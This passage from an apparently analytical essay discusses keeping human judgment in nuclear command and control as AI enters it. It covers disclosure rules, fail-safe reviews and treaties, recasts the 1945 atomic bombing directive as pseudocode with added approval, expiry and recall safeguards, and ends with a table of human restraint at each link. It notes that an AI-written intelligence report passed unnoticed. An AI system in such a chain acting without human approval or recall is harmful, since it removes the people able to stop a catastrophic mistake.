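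Shanahan worries most about those other uses, because a nuclear decision may depend on them without anyone knowing. He wants governments to study every system that could influence such a decision, including conventional weapons and intelligence networks. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, not counting the ordinary systems that feed them. He also wants specialists to attack the systems to find weaknesses, and wants officials to be required to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

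Disclosing that AI helped write a report takes little effort, and it would have been useful in the case of the Chinese ship, where an AI-written report looked like any other. Disclosure will be less useful once nearly every report involves some AI, because the label will no longer help readers tell which reports need extra checking. Readers would then need to know which claims came from the model and where to find the original evidence.

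The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear risks, wants regular "fail-safe reviews". These are comprehensive, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

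NORAD's failures in 1979 and 1980 are a good argument for such reviews, because outsiders looking at the whole system might have noticed that its staff could not see the warnings it was sending. But a review every few years could miss a great deal if suppliers replace their models every few months, so a major change of model would have to trigger a new review.

Experts also disagree about treaties. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. Lin thinks such agreements are impossible to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise that code.

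Lin's objection matters less for some safeguards than for others. A country that keeps people checking its own warnings is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to act alone. AI that finds hidden missile submarines is a harder case, because it gives its owner an advantage and puts the other side in danger. A promise not to build it would also be hard to trust without inspection.

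### The directive of 25 July 1945 as a program

The order for the atomic bombings makes a convenient test of these safeguards, because it is short enough to write as a program. This version follows the text of Handy's memo:

```
targets = Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata, Nagasaki

repeat until someone cancels:
    if the date is after about 3 August
    and a bomb is ready
    and the weather over a target allows visual bombing:
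        bomb that target
```

The memo attaches the weather condition only to the first bomb, but the commanders applied it to the second as well.

From 3 August, only the weather would have delayed the program. It would have run on 6 August, when the sky over Hiroshima was clear enough. On 9 August, when another bomb was ready, it would have rejected Kokura and accepted Nagasaki only when a hole opened in the cloud. It would then have waited for the third bomb and run again on the first clear day after 17 or 18 August.

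Japan's surrender on 14 August would not have stopped the program, because none of its conditions concerns Japan. The program could also have sent the third bomb to Hiroshima, since it never removes a bombed city from the target list. Officers would have avoided both errors because they understood the purpose of the order and would have supplied the missing conditions themselves. Software might not, and this kind of restraint is easily lost in automation because nobody has ever had to write it down.

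In reality Truman cancelled the standing order on 10 August. Four changes could have made the program less dependent on his doing so.

Suppose the bombing order had required the president's approval for each strike. Getting it would have taken an exchange of radio messages, and if nobody had asked him, or he had not answered, there would have been no attack. Truman would almost certainly have approved Hiroshima. Before Nagasaki, he would at least have learned that a second attack was coming, which he may not have known. We can only guess whether he would have refused. By Wellerstein's account, the mission was already under way when Stimson described the destruction of Hiroshima to him on 8 August, so the request might have come too early for that to affect his answer. For the third bomb, Marshall did require the president's approval, in a note he wrote on Groves's memo.

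An expiry date would have ended the order even if everyone in Washington had forgotten about it, but the effect would have depended on the date. A two-week limit, ending on 8 August, would have required Spaatz to get a new directive before bombing Nagasaki, while a three-week limit, ending on 15 August, would have stopped only the third bomb. The better date is clear only in hindsight, because nobody knew in July when the second bomb would matter. Marshall or Handy might also have renewed the order without consulting the president. The planners, who had already brought the second attack forward to avoid bad weather, might have done the same to attack before the order expired.

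A plain description of the targets would have replaced the four names with something like "cities, with the bomb aimed at the centre, where most of the dead will be civilians". A machine would bomb the cities just as readily after reading this, so the description helps only if a person has to read it before approving the attack. Truman's journal suggests that the description would have surprised him. He might have asked for a different target, as Marshall had in May, or for a warning to the inhabitants. But on 14 August, when he knew what the bomb did to a city, he still told a British diplomat that he saw no alternative to using one on Tokyo.

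The last change is to add a recall channel to the aircraft and make someone responsible for watching for a reason to use it. Truman could then have acted on what Stimson told him on 8 August even if the mission had begun, though nothing suggests that he considered doing so. A recall also needs a code that an enemy cannot imitate and instructions for the crew in case the radio fails.

With all four changes, and the earlier expiry date, the program looks like this:

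```
targets = Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata, Nagasaki
          (cities; aim at the centre; most of the dead
           will be civilians)

repeat until someone cancels or 8 August has passed:
    if the date is after about 3 August
    and a bomb is ready
    and the weather over a target allows visual bombing
    and the president has read the description
        and approved this strike:
            send the aircraft
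            if a recall arrives before release:
                bring the bomb back
            otherwise:
                bomb the target
```

Hiroshima would probably still have been bombed under this version. Bombing Nagasaki would have required someone to renew the order and Truman to approve the attack, and he could have changed his mind while the plane was in the air. He could have spared the city at any of these three points if he had wanted to.

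### Link by link

Human judgment is most valuable where a person can find information the software has not provided and has time to act on it. The case for keeping it is therefore strong in warning, target selection and authorization, and weaker for missile crews as they work today. Keeping the crews adds little delay, though, because they can already launch within minutes of an order.

| Link | Restraint on record | What automation removes | Case for keeping a human | Cost in speed or reliability |
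|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Duty officers dismissed false attacks in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov did in 1983 | The comparison with separate sensors, and knowledge of the wider situation | Strong, if officers can see the original sensor data | A few of the president's minutes, and some risk of dismissing a real attack |
| Target selection | Stimson kept Kyoto off the list | The chance for someone to ask what is at the target | Strong, because planners work years ahead | Slower changes to war plans, but almost no delay in a crisis |
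| Advice | Perroots advised against an alert in 1983 | Independent opinions, and doubts about the evidence | Strong when there are hours or days, weaker when there are minutes | Time for discussion, and the adviser's own biases |
| Authorization | Truman after 10 August 1945 and in Korea; Kennedy in 1962 | The only decision that weighs the war against the peace after it | Strongest, and the nuclear pledges all cover it | Weapons on the ground may be lost if the leader waits or is out of reach |
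| Transmission | The Joint Chiefs held back a draft order to MacArthur in 1951, though not a nuclear one | A senior officer's chance to ask for the reason | Moderate, and best when no attack is on its way | Delay, and a risk that officers obstruct a lawful order |
| Execution | Officers on B-59 calmed their captain in 1962; no crew is known to have refused a genuine nuclear order | A possible refusal, and judgment when communications fail | Weak for missile crews, stronger for isolated submarines and for troops facing civilians | Little delay, but a crew might refuse a justified order or act without one |
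| Recall | Officials stopped the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 | Someone who notices that the reason for the attack has gone | Strong for aircraft and ships; impossible for missiles in flight | An enemy could fake or jam the signal |
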